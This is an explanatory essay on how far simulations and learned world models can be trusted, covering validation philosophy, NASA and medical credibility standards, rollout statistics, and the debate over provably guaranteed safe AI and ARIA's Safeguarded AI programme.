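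A successful prediction doesn't prove the model right either. Even if the ball lands at 8.7 metres as predicted, other models predict the same landing point. Two errors can also cancel, as the missing air and the artificially weak elastic band did in the simulator fitted to a single throw.

Oreskes and colleagues especially criticize a common procedure in which modellers tune a model to half of their data and then "verify" it on the other half. The second comparison usually goes badly, and the modellers adjust the model again, which makes the second half part of the tuning data. Even a model that fits all past data may contain errors too small to notice over the measurement period but large enough to matter over the life of a waste dump.

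The logic is sound, but it applies to every empirical claim, including the claim that an ordinary bridge will stand until tomorrow, so an engineer can't use it alone to decide which models to use. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions can confirm a model, making it more probable without proving it. They also accept that many varied successes confirm a model more than a few similar ones.

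Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, would test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and thinks that even confirmation is the wrong aim. Modellers usually know that their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. If they treat good predictions as confirming the model in general, they may trust it on questions where the simplifications matter.

This claim has two versions. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it that once achieves the purpose, which can happen by luck, as with the weak elastic band. It is adequate for a type of use if any use of that type would very likely achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a storm surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center run to predict whether the sea will pass a danger level in the next 48 hours. Whether it is adequate depends on the coast, the forecasters, their method, the circumstances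 (including a climate like today's) and the question they are asking. The same model might be inadequate for planning a sea wall to last a century.

This standard seems more useful for testing designs, because an engineer can gather evidence that a simulator meets it and can also find that it doesn't. But past success counts for less under this standard. If a simulator has correctly predicted a thousand tennis-ball throws, that is little reason to trust its predictions about a catapult with a sling.

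### Grading a simulation's credibility

NASA developed its standard in response to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The investigation called for better development, documentation and use of models across the agency, according to a NASA handbook. Engineers now have to grade the model's general capability and the results of each use on a scale from 0 to 4, according to the software company ESRD. Level 0 means insufficient evidence. For validation, level 4 means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full range of operation (Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*).

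Several of the standard's terms correspond to the five premises. The "domain of validation" is the set of inputs for which the model's results have agreed well with measurements or another accepted reference. Results outside that domain are extrapolations. "Input pedigree" is a record of where each number came from and how it was processed before entering the model. "Results robustness" means that slight changes in the inputs don't change the answer much, so a catapult shot that bounces the ball off two posts would have low robustness.

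The grades are not probabilities, so a level 3 doesn't mean the prediction is 75 percent likely to be right. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, an early NASA paper on such a scale by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, compares the level of rigour a decision requires with the level the modellers achieved. The gap shows a manager where the evidence is thin.

Medical engineers start with the decision that a simulation will inform. V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, defines a model's credibility as trust, based on all the available evidence, in its predictions for a particular "context of use", the role that the model plays in answering a specific question (Pathmanathan 2024, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*). The model needs more evidence the more the decision relies on it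 and the more harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that helps choose which of three heart valves to test first needs less evidence than one that replaces the test.

In an example from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer combines a model's predictions with physical fatigue tests to estimate a device's safety margin under the worst expected load. The FDA's guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers models built from physics or other first principles, so it would not cover a world model that learned from video.

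### No failures in 3,000 runs

Suppose a catapult succeeds in all of 3,000 independent rollouts. If it failed once in 1,000 throws on average, it would have only a 4.97 percent chance of doing this. The designer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only in the modelled world, because all 3,000 rollouts used the same simulated air.

The bound also assumes that the designer chose the catapult before seeing the results. If a search runs 3,000 rollouts on each of 100 catapults that fail once in 1,000 throws, the chance that at least one gets through without a failure is more than 99 percent. A catapult chosen this way needs 3,000 new rollouts before the bound applies to it.

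Doubt about the model soon matters more than the number of rollouts. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the model has a false premise that would make the real catapult miss half the time. That adds 1 percentage point to the expected failure rate, ten times the 0.1 percent bound from the rollouts. Three million perfect rollouts would lower the bound to 1 in a million but would not reduce the 1 percentage point due to doubt about the model. Thirty real throws without a miss show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, but they are subject to every effect present that day, including those nobody thought of.

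Real trials also have limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is fair if "probably" is meant weakly, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. For 95 percent confidence, the car would need to cover about 3 million miles without an intervention. The estimate might also stop being true if other drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

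### Replacing runs with proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger guarantees than sampling can give, mainly for AI systems whose failures could be catastrophic. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model, which can be hand-written or learned, describes mathematically what follows from the system's actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

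The smaller catapult shows how this differs from sampling. Suppose the specification requires the ball to land in the bin at every launch speed from 9.8 to 10 metres per second and every angle from 44 to 46 degrees. The formula for a throw in a vacuum gives a shortest throw of 9.78 metres and a longest of 10.19 metres over those ranges. The bin extends from 9.75 to 10.25 metres, and the lowest throw clears the 2-metre wall at a height of 2.36 metres, so every throw succeeds, including those with rare combinations of speed and angle that 3,000 rollouts might miss.

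The proof is equally valid for a tennis ball that will land more than a metre short of the predicted spot. This is the main objection to the proposal. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that the proof only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather put the effort into working out directly what could go wrong.

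The 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* supports the objection with the example of the *Perseverance* rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof didn't cover the parachute, the Martian air or a defective transistor. By one analysis the essay cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other four fifths. The essay adds that even a correct proof about a machine describes a design, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they are given matches it.

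Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and give three replies. The first is that the model should include its own uncertainty. For example, if the designer enters a wide range of drag coefficients for the tennis ball, the verifier will find no proof for any single launch speed. Nobody can model people precisely, so they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold in each case. A catapult's specification could allow for a child standing anywhere within 5 metres of the bin, without guessing how likely each spot is.

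If the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*n*. But *e* has to be measured. If 3,000 independent comparisons with reality turn up no error, *e* is below about 1 in 1,000, and a property proved for a throw of 143 steps is then guaranteed to hold with a probability of only 87 percent. The proof removes the uncertainty about what follows from the model, but experiments still limit how confident we can be that the model matches reality.

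Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This seems weaker, because a dangerous system might succeed without accurate predictions by correcting errors as they arise, as the robot that balances a broom does.

The third is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down where people can check them. The objectors could accept this and still doubt that the result should be called "guaranteed". Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. That is a strong argument for models, but bridge engineers achieved this improvement with estimates and safety margins, not proofs of safety.

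The disagreement is partly about which questions need a proof. The essay argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would mean simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells, when the leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A commenter replied that the proposals ask for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Steve Omohundro, co-author of an earlier proposal of this kind, answered in the essay's comments that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. This approach works for hazards that somebody has already listed.

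### Proofs over learned models in 2026

The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research agency. It first aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems, because it expected general-purpose models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025)).

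The programme's new plan from May 2026 moves the £18 million set aside for that training into tools for writing and checking formal models. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers to be less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Software is also much closer to a closed system than a catapult. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

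*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) shows why. In its experiment, an AI system explored video games with unknown rules, wrote down the rules it inferred and proved theorems about them in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In two levels, the researchers allowed slightly too few moves to win. In all six runs, the system proved that no sequence of moves could win, including sequences it had never tried.

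All six proofs were valid for the learned rules, but two gave the wrong minimum cost for the real game. In one, the system proved that winning costs at least 20 units, when the true minimum is 19. It hadn't discovered that the player's block can collect fuel by growing onto it. With a budget of 19, it would have proved that a winnable level was impossible. After the researchers told it only that a lower-cost win existed, it experimented further, corrected the rule and proved the right bound. The other wrong run recovered in the same way.

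Writing down the assumptions helped to find errors, consistent with the third reply. Pan and colleagues planted one false rule in a model and had an AI system look for a case where the model was wrong. The system found one in 16 of 42 attempts, and in 29 when it also had the list of rules that the proof relied on.

They also showed that five of the six proofs could be extended to the real games. They did this by checking every relevant move in the game's own program, which nobody can do with the physical world. For learned models of physical systems, *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) finds no accepted way to certify in advance that a neural network's prediction will be valid for a particular question, though engineers have long had such certificates for simpler, linear models. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and also concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show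 that a world model is safe to act on.

### Could a very capable AI skip most experiments?

People disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI could design new machines, medicines or materials that work when built almost entirely by simulation, or would need laboratories and prototypes much as human engineers do. The answer affects how quickly such an AI could change the world, because experiments take time however fast the designer thinks.

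Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter. From this, proponents of simulation argue that engineers experiment mainly because their programs are too crude or too slow, and that a capable AI could write better ones. They add that it could also learn from the millions of published experiments.

Above all, a designer can avoid systems that chaos or computational complexity makes practically impossible to predict. If the AI's estimates of a chemical bond's strength are off by up to 5 percent, it can design a tool that applies 10 percent more force than the estimate. It can also add backups. If three independent mechanisms each work 94 percent of the time, all three fail together about once in 4,600 attempts.

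Sceptics reply that knowing the laws doesn't mean we can compute their consequences. An exact quantum description of *n* interacting particles with two states each requires 2ⁿ numbers. That is about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that often work well, but they still find many catalysts and superconductors by trial and error. A safety margin doesn't help a designer who is unsure which substance a reaction will produce. Backups help less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests if they were all tested with the same flawed model.

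Another argument is that a simulation can leave out effects that nobody thinks to include. In one factory, a robot loaded parts into a cutting machine while a hose washed away the metal chips. If somebody bumped the hose, chips slowly piled up in the wrong place, and hours later the robot could no longer position the part. To predict this, a simulation would have had to include the shape of the chips, the flow of the coolant, the wear of the cutting tool and a passing worker bumping the hose. The physical laws involved were all familiar, but an engineer would hardly have thought to simulate that combination before it caused trouble.

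Each argument seems right about a different kind of technology. For a machine made of familiar parts with generous margins, past experiments already support the first two premises, and a good simulator could replace most new experiments. For a material that depends on poorly understood quantum effects, or a factory that has to run for years, the experiments that would show what the model should contain haven't been done. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle the matter, because a proof is a closed system in Oreskes and colleagues' sense.

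A direct test would be to give an AI a range of design problems, allow it no new experiments, build its first design for each, and count how many work. The problems would have to include unfamiliar devices, because success with ordinary catapults would be weak evidence that the AI could design those too.
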